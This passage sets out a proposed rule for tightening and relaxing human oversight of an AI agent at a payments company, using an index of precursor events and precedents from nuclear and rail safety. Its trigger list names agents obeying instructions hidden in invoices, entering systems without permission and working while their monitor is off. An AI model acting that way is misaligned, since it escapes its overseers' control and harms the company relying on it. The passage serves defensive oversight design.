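These replies suggest a rule with five parts. For the payments company, it might look like this:

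| Part | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Immediate triggers | Restricts the agent the same day if it obeys instructions hidden in an invoice, enters a system it has no permission to use, or works while its monitor is off |
| Index | Adds up the scores of other events from the past 13 weeks, counting each risk once, and brings in a second approver when the total passes the break-even point |
| Harm check | Reviews the probabilities if losses are well above what the index implied |
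| Independent scoring | Has someone outside the team that runs the agent set the failure rates in advance and score the serious events |
| Condition for relaxing | Removes the second approver only after fixing the cause, testing the repair, and seeing two quarters with an index well below the break-even point |

The company needs to be careful about relaxing oversight when the index falls, because tighter review lowers the index even if the agent hasn't changed. If a second approver prevents 80% of losses, an index of 0.52 falls to about 0.10, and removing the approver would return it to 0.52. When deciding whether to relax oversight, the company should calculate the index as if the second approver were not there.

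The gap between the levels for tightening and relaxing oversight also keeps the company from switching back and forth whenever the index moves slightly. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, the supervisor switched less often when each handover carried a higher penalty. Switching burdens a real company too, since it has to find and train the second approver.

### Which parts have precedents

Other fields have long used immediate triggers. Gomez and colleagues modelled theirs on international health rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. Gomez and colleagues would act before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. Yan and colleagues also say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their gradual method does not provide.

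The nearest precedent for combining triggers with a risk estimate is NRC's *IMC 0309* (2023), a manual for deciding when to send inspectors after a single event. It lists fixed criteria that staff can use alone or with a probabilistic risk assessment. But it doesn't cover lasting changes in oversight based on many events.

Britain's railways also use a weighted index, the Precursor Indicator Model. According to RSSB's *Safety Risk Analysis*, it tracks more than 50 potential causes of collisions and derailments, using the past year's near misses, faults and errors. Collier's *Regional risk monitoring with the Precursor Indicator Model* explains that the model weights events by severity, counting one death as equal to ten major injuries, and adjusts for the growth in rail traffic. The model shows managers where to direct their attention but does not trigger restrictions automatically. The American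 nuclear programme is also an imperfect precedent, because it has focused mainly on the combined risk from all plants, while a rule for agents would have to judge one company or even one agent.

The same railways provide a precedent for using harm as a check. Their regulator, ORR, assesses safety using both actual deaths and injuries and the risk modelled from precursors, so either measure can expose a problem with the other.

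The nuclear system again provides the best example of relaxing oversight. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* notes that the Waterford plant was in the top performance category for 2025 after resolving issues of low safety significance during the year. For AI agents, there is mostly advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements when performance data show that an agent is reliable. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* gives each grant of authority an expiry date, so somebody has to renew it.

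Nobody has tested the whole combination on AI agents, and existing tests of agents record little of what an index would need. Bouke reviewed 102 evaluations and found only 11 that fully distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones. None published everything needed to estimate how the chances of completing a task, stopping safely and going out of bounds change over repeated attempts.

Companies could start by calculating the index without acting on it and comparing it with their later losses. One company would learn very slowly whether the index is accurate, because even an index of 0.52 implies only about two losses a year. Fifty similar companies with that index that pooled their results would expect about 26 losses a quarter if the index were right and 13 if it were double the true rate, so a year of data should be enough to show which is the case.
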